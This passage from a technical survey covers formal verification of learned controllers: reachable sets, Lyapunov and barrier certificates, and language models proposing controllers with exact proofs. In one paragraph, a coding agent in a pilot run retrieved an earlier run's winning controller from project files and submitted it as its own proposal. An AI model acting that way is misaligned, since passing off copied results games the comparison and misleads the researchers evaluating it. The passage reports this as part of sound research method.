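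The same equations are manageable with other controllers. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) certified three controllers for the docking task until the spacecraft had docked. Each controller was a network that compiles into a Boolean circuit. This kind of network divides the state space into cells and assigns one fixed action to each, so the action within a cell is known exactly and step 2 adds no error. The controllers failed their first check, and a repair procedure then changed the actions in some cells. The controller that had behaved worst needed changes in 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of its total. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) reports that a team including Stanford researchers proved that another two-dimensional docking network always docks, and never at an unsafe speed, from anywhere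 in a bounded region. It also says that such proofs remain limited to small systems with fairly simple dynamics.

### What training changes

The navigation benchmark was designed to test whether training affects verification. A robot starts near (3, 3) and must be within half a metre of the origin in each direction after six seconds, without entering a square obstacle. The benchmark has two alternative controllers for this robot, each a network with two hidden layers of 64 ReLUs. One was trained with standard reinforcement learning. The other was trained using whole sets of uncertain states instead of single points, which discourages the network from reacting sharply to small changes.

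CORA verified the standard network in 412 seconds and the robust one in 2.3, about 180 times faster. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 640 pieces for the standard network but only 25 for the robust one. JuliaReach and immrax verified only the robust network. In the discrete-time runs by Akinwande and colleagues, CLIPPER took 865 seconds for the standard network and 106 for the robust one.

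The cart example suggests why. Halving both of its controller's coefficients leaves the cart stable and reduces the growth of the box with separate bounds from a factor of 2 per step to about 1.6. After 30 steps, the number in the navigation task, the box is nearly 700 times narrower than with the original coefficients.

If the verification tool is correct, a badly trained network can lead to a violation or an "unknown" but never a false "verified". Training does heavily affect whether the tool can reach a definite verdict, though the size of the effect is uncertain because the benchmark compares only one pair of networks on one task. An authority could therefore judge a proof without examining the training run, but a developer who wants a proof still has to consider how the network is trained.

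All three tools that analysed the "more robust" double-pendulum controller found a violation, though its limit was tighter than the one for the "less robust" controller.

### What a few seconds are worth

In the cruise-control benchmark, the car in front brakes suddenly, and the proof covers only the next five seconds. When those five seconds end, that car is still braking and travelling at about 23 m/s, so the proof does not rule out a collision in the sixth second.

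The starting sets are small too. The unicycle proof covers positions in a 5 cm by 5 cm square, headings within a range of 0.01 radians and speeds within a range of 0.01 m/s. Covering a 10 m by 10 m square, with every heading and all speeds up to 2 m/s, would take about five billion such sets. CORA takes eight seconds per set, so one machine would need more than a thousand years. Larger sets would reduce the number but loosen the enclosures.

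Short proofs can be chained, however. If the enclosure at the end of one proof lies inside the starting set of another, the second proof can continue from there. If it lies inside its own starting set, the same proof can be repeated forever. Suppose the cart starts anywhere with |x| ≤ 1 and |v| ≤ 1. Computing with zonotopes gives |x| ≤ 0.97 and |v| ≤ 0.89 after three steps, so the cart is back in the starting set. Since |x| never exceeds 1.5 in between, the three-step computation proves that |x| ≤ 1.5 at every future sampling instant. The argument fails with boxes because they never shrink enough to fit inside the starting set.

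Kresse and colleagues use a similar test, which certifies a controller for unlimited time once the enclosure at one step contains the enclosure at the next and no unsafe state has appeared. On a cruise-control task with the car ahead moving at constant speed, all five of their repaired controllers passed for starting states covering about 96% of the region in which braking can still prevent a collision.

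Chaining proofs is harder when the system has a long way to go. The docking speed limit implies that even the nearest starting point is at least 340 seconds from the target, so the journey would need at least nine 40-second proofs. Each join can also lose precision. Akinwande and colleagues describe how Cai, Fan and Bak tried to verify braking controllers that work from camera images. Cai, Fan and Bak divided the state space into 10,000 cells, computed up to three steps at a time and rounded the result outwards to whole cells. For one controller, they could neither prove nor refute safety for 3,868 cells.

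A chain can also end early if it reaches an invariant proved by other means, such as a control envelope or a Lyapunov function. Jain and colleagues certify a linear docking controller that starts 1.1 to 1.3 m from the target, using the same equations with a slightly different orbital rate. A spacecraft that has obeyed the benchmark's speed limit for 40 seconds is still at least 83 m away, so further proofs would have to cover most of the approach before that controller could take over.

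## Finding and checking Lyapunov and barrier certificates

Reachability analysis follows the loop through time, and its enclosures tend to grow as it proceeds. A certificate avoids this growth because its conditions concern only a single step or instant, although they must hold for every state in a region. The cart's certificate in the first section was a short quadratic formula. Researchers usually don't know such a formula for a neural controller, so they train a second neural network to act as the certificate and then try to prove that it meets the conditions.

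### What a certificate has to satisfy

*A general framework for verification and control of dynamical models* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2025) collects the conditions for continuous-time plants. If the closed loop, with the controller substituted in, is x′ = f(x), then V changes along a trajectory at the rate V̇ = ∇V·f(x).

| Certificate | Conditions | Theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov function V | V = 0 at the equilibrium; V > 0 and V̇ < 0 everywhere else in the region | Every trajectory that starts close enough converges to the equilibrium |
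| Barrier function B | B ≤ 0 on the starting states; B > 0 on the unsafe states; Ḃ < 0 wherever B = 0 | No trajectory from a starting state ever becomes unsafe |
| Reach-while-avoid certificate V | V ≤ 0 on the starting states; V > 0 on the boundary of the safe set; V̇ ≤ −γ wherever V ≤ 0 outside the goal, for some γ > 0 | Every trajectory from a starting state reaches the goal in finite time and stays safe until then |

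The Lyapunov theorem does not specify how close to the equilibrium a system must start for the guarantee to hold. To cover a given set of starting states, an engineer needs a number β such that the set where V ≤ β contains all of them and lies inside the region where the conditions hold.

The barrier theorem holds because B would have to rise through zero for the system to reach an unsafe state, but B is always falling at zero. In the reach-while-avoid case, V has a minimum on the safe set, so it cannot fall at rate γ forever. The trajectory must eventually leave the part of the set where V is falling, and it can only do so by entering the goal. The proof does not cover what happens afterwards. The loop may leave the goal and even become unsafe, so a machine that keeps running needs another barrier function to keep it near the goal.

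*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) uses a discrete version for digital controllers, with constants α > β and ε > 0. V must be at most β on the starting states and at least α on the unsafe ones. From every non-goal state with V ≤ β, one step must lower V by at least ε. A condition on the border alone would not be enough, because a discrete step can jump across it.

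Most network verifiers accept only boxes as input regions, and a trajectory can leave a box even while V falls. If the box for the cart is |x| ≤ 1, |v| ≤ 1, then from the corner x = v = 1, V falls from 5.5 to about 4.1, but the cart moves to x = 1.5, outside the box. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* therefore has the verifier check that, for every state in the box, either V ≥ ρ, or V falls by at least a fixed fraction and the next state is also in the box. The cart meets this condition with ρ = 55/32, so the certified region is the part of the box where V < ρ.

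Using a neural network for V does not relax any of these conditions. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) objects to claims that a learned certificate makes a neural controller unconditionally stable. The theorem applies to one equilibrium in one region for one set of equations.

### Why samples are not enough

Researchers train a certificate network by sampling states at random and penalising it wherever a condition fails. A training loss of zero means that no sampled state violates a condition, but states between the samples still might.

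The cart shows how this can happen. Consider the candidates V = x² + bxv + v², where b is the only number to learn. (The certificate from the first section is twice the one with b = 0.75.) One step lowers V by

(b/2 − 1/4)x² + (b − 3/4)xv + (11/16 − b/8)v²

which is positive everywhere except at the origin if b lies between about 0.537 and 1.863. The candidate b = 0.536 just misses. It fails only where x is between 5.0 and 6.9 times v, a pair of thin wedges that contain one state in sixty. A hundred random states from a disc around the origin have nearly one chance in five of missing both wedges.

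Random samples are more likely to miss violations when the system has more variables. If the violations in a four-variable system fill a region spanning 1% of each variable's range, that region is one hundred-millionth of the state space, and a million random samples would miss it 99% of the time. Samples can support a proof if we also know how fast the function can change between them, but they must then form a dense grid, which has the same problem with many variables as the grid methods in the previous section.

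### Counterexample-guided synthesis

The usual remedy is to alternate between training and proof:

1. Train a candidate on a finite set of states until no condition fails at any of them.
2. Have a solver search the whole region for a state where a condition fails.
3. If the solver proves that there is none, stop. The candidate is a certificate.
4. Otherwise, add the violating state to the training set and return to step 1.

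For the cart, suppose training starts with b = 0. The solver returns x = 1, v = 0, the state where this candidate failed in the first section. Fixing this violation requires b > 0.5. Suppose the next round overshoots to b = 1.9. The solver then returns x = −0.8, v = 1, where V rises by 0.02. Fixing this second violation requires b < 1.864. In the third round, b = 1.2, and the solver proves that no violation exists.

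Edwards and colleagues built this loop into a tool called Fossil 2.0, which can train a controller at the same time. A single counterexample teaches a network little, so the tool also adds a cloud of points around it and moves along the gradient to find worse violations nearby. It rounds the network's coefficients before the solver sees them, so that the proof is about the rounded numbers. They ran each benchmark ten times from different random starts, and all ten runs succeeded on 17 of the 25 benchmarks in their results. A selection:

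| Property | State variables | Certificate | Mean time (s) | Training only (s) | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence from a given set | 3 | 8 neurons, quadratic | 39.1 | 0.03 | 10 of 10 |
| Convergence from a given set | 2 | 5 neurons, squared tanh | 1.2 | 0.02 | 5 of 10 |
| Safety | 8 | 10 neurons, linear | 52.0 | 32.8 | 7 of 10 |
| Safety, with a tanh controller | 3 | 15 neurons, tanh | 11.9 | 2.5 | 9 of 10 |
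| Reach while avoiding | 3 | 5 neurons, quadratic | 16.1 | 5.8 | 8 of 10 |
| Reach, avoid, then remain | 2 | two networks of 12 neurons | 27.0 | 9.9 | 10 of 10 |

These problems are small. Almost all the controllers were linear, and the eight-variable benchmark needed only a linear certificate. In the first row, the solver's search took nearly all the time.

### Comparing the checkers

A satisfiability solver looks for values that make a formula true. Given the negation of the certificate's conditions, it either returns a state that violates them or proves that none exists. Fossil uses two such solvers, Z3 and dReal. Z3 is restricted to polynomials, while dReal also handles functions such as sine and tanh, up to a small tolerance. dReal never misses a violation, but it may report a state that only comes close to violating the conditions, so it can reject a valid certificate. Both solvers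 slow down sharply as variables are added.

Sum-of-squares methods do automatically what the first section did by hand for the cart, writing a polynomial as a sum of squares to show that it is never negative. Finding the squares is a convex optimisation problem, which computers solve well, and the same computation can find V. The method needs polynomial equations, however, and it can miss valid certificates because some polynomials that are never negative are not sums of squares. Edwards and colleagues also call such numerical methods generally unsound, since an answer in rounded arithmetic may not satisfy the conditions exactly. (Converting it to exact fractions and checking again would settle the matter.)

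Bound propagation with branch-and-bound computes a lower limit on a function over a region and splits the region if the limit is not good enough. A tiny network that Edwards and colleagues use to introduce solvers is small enough to show the method by hand:

g(x) = tanh(2 − 2x) − 3 tanh(1 − x) + 3/2

The task is to prove that g is positive for all x ≥ 0. For x ≥ 1, the first term is at least −1 and the second at least 0, so g is at least 0.5. Between 0 and 1, bounding each term separately gives:

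| Range of x | Lower bound on g | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | −0.78 | split |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.11 | proved |
| 0 to 0.5 | −0.02 | split |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.36 | proved |
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.12 | proved |

The true minimum is 0.18, at x = 0. The first bound is far too low because it treats the two terms as independent, although both depend on the same x. The cart's boxes were too wide for the same reason.

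The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN reduces this error by bounding each nonlinear operation between two straight lines instead of two constants. It works backwards from the output to the input, which preserves much of the connection between terms that depend on the same variable. It treats the plant, the policy and the certificate as one formula, so the same procedure works for Lyapunov and barrier conditions. Before computing any bounds, it uses gradients to search for a violation, since one is enough to reject the candidate. A graphics processor can then bound tens of thousands of pieces of the region at once. If time runs out, the tool returns "unknown".

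The drop in V shrinks to zero near the equilibrium, so even a tiny error in the bound makes the check fail there. The usual solution is to leave a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium out of the check. The theorem then guarantees that trajectories enter a small set around the equilibrium and stay in it, but not that they converge to the equilibrium itself.

The same bounds can guide training. Because they vary smoothly with the network's weights, training can raise the proved lower bound directly instead of raising the values at sampled states. According to the alpha-beta-CROWN tutorial, the final check for a quadrotor moving in a plane was five times faster after this kind of training than after training on counterexamples. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) uses a loss that covers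 whole sets of states. A loss of zero proves that the certificate is valid, so no separate check is needed.

### Docking in stages

Mandal and colleagues applied counterexample-guided synthesis to the two-dimensional docking task, using the same equations and speed limit as the competition benchmark in the previous section. Ordinary reinforcement learning gave erratic results. For example, two networks docked in all 4,000 of their simulated approaches, but the one with two layers of 64 units always obeyed the speed limit, while the one with two layers of 32 obeyed it only 5% of the time.

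The policy had two layers of 20 ReLUs, and the certificate had two layers of 30. The networks had to be small because the verifier, Marabou, analyses both at once. Both were retrained after each counterexample, for up to twelve hours. Of 25 runs with a plain reach-while-avoid certificate, only one succeeded, and it covered starting positions within 1 m of the target along each axis.

Filtering improved on this by using ordinary code around the certificate network to set V to −10 in the goal and to 1.2 in every unsafe state. The condition on unsafe states then holds automatically, so training can focus on the other conditions. With filtering, all five runs succeeded for starts within 2 m, taking two hours on average. Some succeeded for 3 m, but none did for 4 or 5 m.

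Chaining certificates extends the guarantee to a larger starting region. The first policy takes the spacecraft to the target from a small region. The second starts from a larger region and takes the spacecraft to the set where the first certificate is at most β, from which the first policy is known to succeed. Each later policy takes the spacecraft to the set certified for the previous one. A simple switching rule selects the policy, and since every stage ends after finitely many steps, the spacecraft reaches the target in finitely many steps. Five stages covered starting positions within 11 m along each axis and took a little over nine hours to produce.

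This is much better than one certificate could do, but the competition benchmark starts 70 to 106 m away along each axis. The proof also gives no useful bound on docking time, because it requires V to fall by only 10⁻⁷ per step. A fall of one unit could take ten million steps, although most of the larger networks docked within about 60 steps in simulation. Such a small drop leaves little room for numerical error in the verifier.

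In *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026) extend the idea to groups of robots and platoons of vehicles. A single certificate for the whole group would need the state of every robot or vehicle as input, so they give each member its own certificate, with conditions that involve only its neighbours. A requirement on the matrix that links these conditions ensures that the whole group converges. They can also transfer certificates from a small group to a larger one with the same structure.

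### ReLU barriers and contraction metrics

ReLU networks make convenient certificates because they are piecewise linear, but the gradient in the barrier condition does not exist at their kinks. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for such a network to be a valid barrier certificate. A solver can therefore refute a bad candidate as well as confirm a good one. Ren, Xue and colleagues believe this is the first method that can do both for ReLU barriers.

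A drone that has to follow many different paths has no single equilibrium to settle at. A contraction metric certifies instead that any two trajectories of the loop approach each other. It assigns to each state a positive definite matrix M, which defines how to measure distance there. Let J be the matrix of partial derivatives of the closed loop, and Ṁ the rate at which M changes along a trajectory. The condition is that

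MJ + JᵀM + Ṁ + 2cM

has no positive eigenvalue anywhere in the region, for some c > 0. The distance between two trajectories then shrinks at least as fast as e^(−ct), provided that they and the shortest path between them stay in the region.

Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, trained a policy and a metric together for a quadrotor with ten state variables. Each network had two hidden layers of 32 units. Bounding every entry of a ten-by-ten matrix over a region leaves 2¹⁰⁰ extreme matrices to test, but a 1994 theorem reduces these to 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Training and proof together took 644 seconds on a desktop. The certified region covers positions within 10 m of the centre, speeds up to 5 m/s along each axis, and roll and pitch up to 22.5 degrees.

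Ten variables is a lot for a method of this kind, but the guarantee does not cover every flight that starts in the region. Harapanahalli and colleagues did not prove that the quadrotor stays in the region, and some of their simulated flights left it before coming back. They do give a simple test for starting states from which it provably stays inside. For a quadrotor hovering level, the limit on roll and pitch makes this test so strict that the starting position must be within about 5 cm of the intended path. A more exact calculation could cover more starting states, but it would have to search for shortest paths under the learned metric. The proof also places no limits on the control inputs.

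### Disturbances, bounded and random

A certificate can still hold under disturbances if V falls fast enough without them. Suppose each step removes at least a fraction κ of V, and a disturbance adds at most ν. The set where V ≤ ρ stays invariant if ν ≤ κρ. The cart's V loses at least an eleventh per step, so the set where V ≤ 2 stays invariant under gusts that add at most 2/11 (about 0.18) to V per step. The same argument can cover errors in the plant model, and Zhou and colleagues include an allowance for them in their conditions.

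Random disturbances may have no strict limit, or one so large that no worst-case proof exists. A supermartingale certificate gives a bound on the probability of failure instead. (A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never above its current one.) The conditions are that B is never negative, that B is at least 1 on unsafe states, and that from every state x

E[B(x⁺)] ≤ B(x)

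The probability of ever becoming unsafe from a starting state x₀ is then at most B(x₀). This is because, if each run is stopped when it becomes unsafe, the average of B over all runs is still at most B(x₀), and every unsafe run contributes a value of at least 1 to that average. Abate traces certificates for probabilistic safety to inequalities of this kind, and certificates for reaching a goal to supermartingale convergence theorems.

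Suppose the cart's motor is erratic, and at each step delivers either half or one and a half times the commanded force, with equal probability. The expected drop in V is then

x²/8 − 3xv/8 + 29v²/32

which is still positive everywhere except at the origin. Dividing V by its smallest value at a distance of D metres gives a valid B. For a cart released at rest from x = 1, the probability of ever getting D metres from the origin is at most 64/(55D²), or 4.7% for D = 5.

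This bound holds for all time because the motor's errors vanish as the cart settles, but gusts continue after that. If gusts change the velocity at each step by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the expected value of V can rise by up to 2σ² per step. The bound after n steps is then (V₀ + 2σ²n)/L, where V₀ is the starting value of V and L is its smallest value at the buffer. For σ = 0.01 m/s, a cart that starts at rest at x = 0.1 and a buffer 2 m away, the bound is 3.2% after 1,000 steps. It exceeds 100% after about five hours, which makes it useless from then on.

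The true probabilities are probably much lower. For the erratic motor, a bound of one in a billion would require a buffer 34 km away, because V grows only with the square of the distance. A certificate that grows exponentially could give the same bound with a much closer buffer. Every result depends on the assumed distribution of the disturbances, which nobody can prove from the equations of motion.

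### A fixed policy or one trained with its certificate

If the policy is fixed, the search can change only the certificate. An authority would need this kind of search to assess someone else's controller. But the policy may have no simple certificate, because nobody trained it to have one.

Mandal et al. and Harapanahalli et al. instead trained the policy and the certificate together. Both theorems concern only the final weights, so they too are independent of the training data and algorithm. But the certified policy is a new one, so the docking proof does not cover the networks that ordinary reinforcement learning had produced.

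When a training loss of zero counts as the proof, the user also has to trust the program that computed the loss. Anyone with the final weights can easily avoid this by recomputing the bounds with separate software, without repeating the training.

None of these methods fully removes the need for trust. When V is a neural network, checking its conditions requires a neural network verifier, and the user again has only that tool's result to rely on.

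A control Lyapunov or control barrier function requires that every state have some permitted action that satisfies its condition. This requirement doesn't depend on a policy, so the function works much like a control envelope and remains valid when the policy is retrained. A run-time monitor can use it to correct a policy's actions. *Physical AI* warns that there may be no suitable action within the motors' limits, or when two barriers conflict, so the check has to include those limits.

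### When the search fails

Failure to find a certificate does not show that the policy is unsafe. In the second row of the table of Fossil results, only five of the ten runs found a certificate, although all ten used the same system, property and network size and differed only in their initial weights and sampled data.

The search for a certificate can fail even when the system is safe. The chosen family of functions may be too simple, as x² + v² was for the cart. Training may get stuck, the solver may run out of time, or the region may include states from which the policy would fail but which the system never reaches. Mathematicians have proved that a certificate must exist for some classes of stable or safe systems, but a network with ten neurons may not be able to represent it.

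A counterexample from the solver is a state where the candidate certificate breaks one of its conditions. It doesn't show that the controller is unsafe, because the closed loop may pass through that state without danger. The exact test by Ren and colleagues likewise refutes only a barrier certificate, not the controller. Refuting the controller requires an actual trajectory into the unsafe set, as in reachability analysis.

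## Letting an AI system propose an explicit controller with its certificate

Most of the work in the last three sections was bounding a neural network's output over a whole region of states. Engineers can avoid that work by using AI only at design time. The AI system proposes a short control formula and a certificate, a checker accepts or rejects the pair, and the machine runs only the formula. In the docking controller of Jain and colleagues, each of two thrusts is a weighted sum of two positions and two velocities, so the flight computer needs only eight weights instead of a neural network.

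### The search

Their method, proof-carrying evolution, searches for the controller and the certificate together. A docking candidate consists of the eight gains and a matrix L. The certificate is V(z) = zᵀPz with P = LLᵀ, where z is the state, so V is positive away from the target whichever permitted numbers the proposer picks. The search runs as follows:

1. Start with 28 candidates, a mixture of textbook and random controllers.
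2. Check each certificate in exact fractions and compute the candidate's score.
3. Keep the six best, ranking every certified candidate above every uncertified one.
4. Make 22 new candidates by randomly changing the survivors. In every third generation, ask a language model for eight of the 22, with the survivors and their scores in the prompt.
5. Go back to step 2. After 24 generations, return the best certified candidate.

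The exact check completes the square, as in the cart example, but with four variables. It rejects the candidate if any square's coefficient is zero or negative.

For the best run of each method, another program turns these coefficients into a proof for the theorem prover Lean. The file already contains the sum of squares, so Lean only has to confirm it. A separate audit rejects any proof that has unfinished steps or assumes more than Lean's three standard axioms.

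### What a docking certificate proves

The spacecraft starts 1.1 to 1.3 m from the target and may travel at up to 0.2 + 0.5r metres per second at a distance of r metres. (The competition benchmark's limit is much stricter, at barely more than 0.2 m/s this close in.) Let c be a value of V that is high enough for the set V ≤ c to contain the three starting states. The checker needs a number λ ≥ 0 such that

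speed² − r²/4 ≤ λV in every state, and λc ≤ 0.04

Inside the set V ≤ c, the squared speed is then at most 0.04 + r²/4, which is below the square of the limit. Since V never rises, the spacecraft stays in this set and is within the speed limit at every future sampling instant.

The certificate also gives a docking time. Suppose V is at least α|z|² and each one-second step multiplies V by at most ρ. Then α|z|² ≤ ρⁿc after n steps, and the spacecraft has provably docked at the first step N for which

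ρᴺc ≤ α × 0.02²

From then on, it stays within 2 cm of the target and below 2 cm/s. The goal of the search is to minimize N.

N depends on the certificate as well as the controller, and the cart shows how strongly. Release it at rest from x = 1 and ask when |z| falls below 0.02 for good. The original V loses at least an eleventh of its value per step, which proves an answer of 88 steps. Computing the rate exactly improves this to 65. Now keep the controller and replace the certificate with

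W = x² + (3/2)xv + v²

One step exactly halves W, and W is at least |z|²/4, so the bound falls to 14 steps. The model cart actually needs 12.

### Three spacecraft problems

Jain and colleagues compared four language models with classical methods on three problems. In docking, the score is N. In pursuit, the target dodges with a thrust of up to 0.01 m/s², and the score is the radius that the pursuer provably approaches whatever the target does. (The radius combines metres and metres per second, as in docking.)

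The third problem is to turn a rigid body to a required orientation, using fifteen gains. The score is the largest attitude error, with the body at rest, that the certified region is guaranteed to contain. The certificate condition here is a degree-4 polynomial inequality in twelve variables, so the search used rounded arithmetic, and the researchers rechecked the best candidate from each run in exact arithmetic.

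Each method had twenty runs per problem, paired so that the evolutionary searches began each run from the same candidates. (The researchers excluded one attitude run each for Astra and gpt-oss because too many model calls had failed.) The table gives medians:

| Method | Docking (steps, lower is better) | Pursuit (radius, lower is better) | Attitude (degrees, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
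| GPT-6 Astra | 38.5 | 0.02857 | 105.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38 | 0.02960 | 98.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68.5 | 0.02986 | 102.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95 | 0.04009 | 99.9 |
| Random mutation alone | 152 | 0.04140 | 98.7 |
| CMA-ES, a standard evolutionary optimiser | 182 | 0.04446 | 105.2 |
| Standard synthesis (docking) or gain grid (pursuit) | 52 | 0.03388 | – |
| Classical certificate optimiser | 40 | 0.02862 | – |
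| Hand-tuned controller | – | – | 126.9 |

Astra and Sol beat standard synthesis in all twenty docking runs, but standard synthesis does not choose its certificate to minimise N. Jain and colleagues therefore added a classical optimiser that does. On docking, they could detect no difference between it and the two leading models. On pursuit, Astra led it by 0.2% until a finer classical search closed the gap. Most of the models' advantage on these two problems seems to have come from choosing better certificates, which classical software can also do.

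The searches in the attitude problem had deliberately weak starting points. When the models wrote only about one proposal in five, no run reached the hand-tuned controller's 126.9 degrees. When Opus wrote every proposal, its median rose to 115.7 degrees and one run reached 128.2. When Sol did, its median fell to 93.7 degrees because it mostly proposed near-copies of the same controller.

### Certificates during the search or afterwards

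Jain and colleagues tested searching for good performance first and looking for a certificate at the end. For a docking task, they generated candidates by random mutation alone and ranked them by their simulated performance. Over twenty runs, the search produced 10,120 new designs, none of which had a valid certificate.

The controllers may have been fine, with only their certificates out of date, so the researchers used two standard methods to look for a new certificate for each of the 9,399 controllers that passed a numerical stability test. They found new certificates for two of the controllers.

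They then repeated the search with one change, reserving three of the six surviving places for certified candidates. This time 515 of the 10,120 new designs had valid certificates, and every run produced some. Ranking by N instead of simulated cost also improved the median docking bound from 344 steps to 152.

The other 9,397 controllers may still be safe. One standard textbook controller stayed within the speed limit in simulation, but the researchers could not certify it. For some aggressive controllers, they could prove stability but found no set V ≤ c that both contained the starting states and stayed within the speed limit. A more flexible certificate might work. Still, the result suggests that training a controller first and certifying it later is risky, at least when the certificates have to be simple.

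### Fixed forms, unlimited thrust and a copied answer

People had already fixed the form of the controller and the certificate, so the language models supplied only the numbers. These experiments do not show whether a model could have produced either form itself.

The docking and pursuit searches also put no limit on the spacecraft's thrust. Jain and colleagues later limited it to 0.2 m/s² for each method's best docking design and certified that 11 of the 12 designs still settle. Some take up to 2.2 times as many steps. Those proofs do not include the speed limit, and no pursuit proof covers a pursuer with limited thrust.

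The pursuit ranking depended on an approximation. Like the cart's equations, the model leaves out the distance that thrust adds within a single step. The researchers rechecked 24 docking and pursuit designs using equations that include this distance. All 24 kept a certificate, and docking times changed little. But the radii of the six best pursuit designs grew by a factor of 2.9 to 4.7, while those of the other six grew by a factor of at most 1.55. In simulations with the corrected equations, the six designs that had ranked best did worse than the other six. The search had found controllers that suited the approximation, and the exact proofs could not reveal this because they used the same approximate equations.

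In a pilot run, a coding agent with access to the project's files found the winning controller from an earlier run and submitted it. The checker correctly accepted it because its certificate was valid. When the researchers hid the files and repeated the run, the result was 2.6 times worse. Copying does not affect the guarantee, but it would have invalidated the comparison between proposers, so proposers in later runs had no access to old results.

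### Language models that write the formula

Other researchers let the model choose the form of the certificate as well. In *Global Lyapunov functions*, Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to propose Lyapunov functions. They generated training examples backwards, starting from random Lyapunov functions and building systems to match, so they didn't have to find a Lyapunov function for each system. On polynomial systems, their transformers did better than existing solvers and people.

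General-purpose language models can propose controllers and certificates without special training. *BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 systems, 68 of which need a controller as well as a certificate. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 41 from a single prompt, and 90 when the researchers gave it solved examples of similar systems and returned the checker's counterexamples for correction. ChatGPT-4o went from 17 to 46 with the same help.

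Some of these problems are easy. One simplifies to a system that sends (x, y) to (−y/100, x/100), which brings every state a hundred times closer to the origin in one step, so a circle around the origin serves as the barrier. The checks were also not always exact, because the framework sometimes replaced functions such as sine with Taylor approximations.

Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, insist on the exact conditions. A language model proposes a certificate and, where needed, a controller. Satisfiability solvers then check each condition, and a language model tries to write a Lean proof of any that they cannot settle. One of their examples is short enough to check by hand. The system is

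x′ = y + u₁
y′ = −0.3x − 0.2(1 + cos x)y − 0.1x³ + u₂

It starts within 0.6 of the origin and must avoid the disc of radius 1 around (2, 2). Neither input may exceed 1 in size. The model proposed u₁ = −x/(1 + x²), u₂ = −y/(1 + y²) and, in the sign convention of the previous section, the barrier B = x² + y² − 1. What remains is to show that B falls wherever x² + y² = 1. Substituting the controller gives

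−Ḃ = 2x²/(1 + x²) + 2y²/(1 + y²) − (1.4 − 0.2x²)xy + 0.4(1 + cos x)y²

On the circle, x² and y² are at most 1, so the first two terms add up to at least x² + y² = 1. The product xy is at most 1/2 in absolute value, so the third term is at least −0.7. The last term is never negative. Therefore −Ḃ is at least 0.3.

None of the four solvers could prove this. Two do not support cosine, one needs bounded variables, and the fourth ran out of time. The language model found a Lean proof on its third attempt, using the same bounds.

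The full method certified 81 of 105 systems, compared with 63 for a single proposal without feedback. Versions using only solvers or only Lean certified 57 and 60, respectively. Fossil 2.0, the tool from the previous section, could handle 49 of the systems. It certified eight under its own conditions, and five of those eight also passed the exact conditions. The language-model method certified 38 of the same 49. Its guarantees rely heavily on the solvers, which settled 253 of the 296 conditions behind the 81 certificates without producing a Lean proof.

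*A constrained symbolic regression approach for Lyapunov function discovery* (2026) describes the transformer method as a local search. It uses branch and bound instead, which can prove that it has found the best formula for its learning problem.

### Repairing a learned controller

Retraining a learned controller that fails verification may fix the failure but create others elsewhere. Kresse and colleagues, whose repaired docking and cruise controllers appeared in the section on reachable sets, change the controller's actions only in the cells of the state space that caused the failure.

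It isn't enough to change the last action before a crash, since a car may by then be going too fast to stop. The procedure therefore works backwards:

1. Follow the reachable set forward until some action may lead to an unsafe state.
2. Look for a safe alternative at that point. If there is none, go back one step and look for an action that keeps the system safe for one step longer, repeating as necessary.
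3. Find a single assignment of actions to cells that satisfies all the repairs found so far, because two repairs may need different actions in the same cell.
4. Resume the forward analysis from the earliest step that the changes affect.

Kresse and colleagues prove that the procedure always ends and that any controller it returns as repaired is safe for the certified period. If it tries every action, it also finds a repair whenever its outer estimates can certify one. In practice it tries only a few actions, because a full search takes too long.

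On cruise control, both repair and retraining on counterexamples produced certified controllers when given the set of states from which a crash is unavoidable. Repair took about 2 seconds and changed 8% of the cells, while retraining took 25 seconds and changed 97%. In a third task, steering a car around two obstacles, the original controller had no accidents in 1,000 simulated runs, but the verifier found a possible one at the third step. The repair changed 39 cells and took 42 seconds. Those cells may contain rare failures that the simulations missed, or the verifier's estimates may have been too loose.

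### Replacing a network with a decision tree

A decision tree compares one measurement at a time with a threshold until it reaches an action. Like the cells above, each end point covers a box of states with a single known action, so verification doesn't require bounding a network's output.

VIPER, a method from 2018, trains a decision tree to imitate a neural network. Its developers proved such a tree correct for the first ten steps of CartPole, a standard task in which a moving cart balances a pole. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) examined six trees with nearly perfect scores on this task, three from VIPER and three trained directly. All six passed for ten steps, but none passed for 200, and one passed for only 27. One of the VIPER trees failed from 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, so ordinary testing would almost certainly have missed the problem.

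König and colleagues then retrained trees from states shortly before the violations that the verifier had found. This raised the average number of verified CartPole steps from 64 to at least 93. No tree reached 200 verified steps, mostly because the verifier ran out of memory. The average score fell from 496 to 423. In a second task, where a car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley, 53 of 60 runs ended with a proof that the car reaches the top within 200 steps from every permitted start. Without the verifier's counterexamples, the same loop produced this proof in 46 runs.

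A proof about a decision tree applies to a physical system only if the system runs that tree. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, trained decision trees to imitate the neural networks controlling a group of five to seven drones, then checked 18 properties of the resulting model. It satisfied 16, including all five safety properties, with a collision probability of 0.3% against a limit of 1%. But the trees matched the networks on only 97.9% of decisions, which leaves about four disagreements per drone in a 200-step flight. They used simulation to argue that the results carry over to the networks. Controlling the drones with the trees instead would remove this mismatch, but the collision probability would still depend on a model of the neighbouring drones estimated from 1,000 simulated runs.

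## Checking the verifier itself

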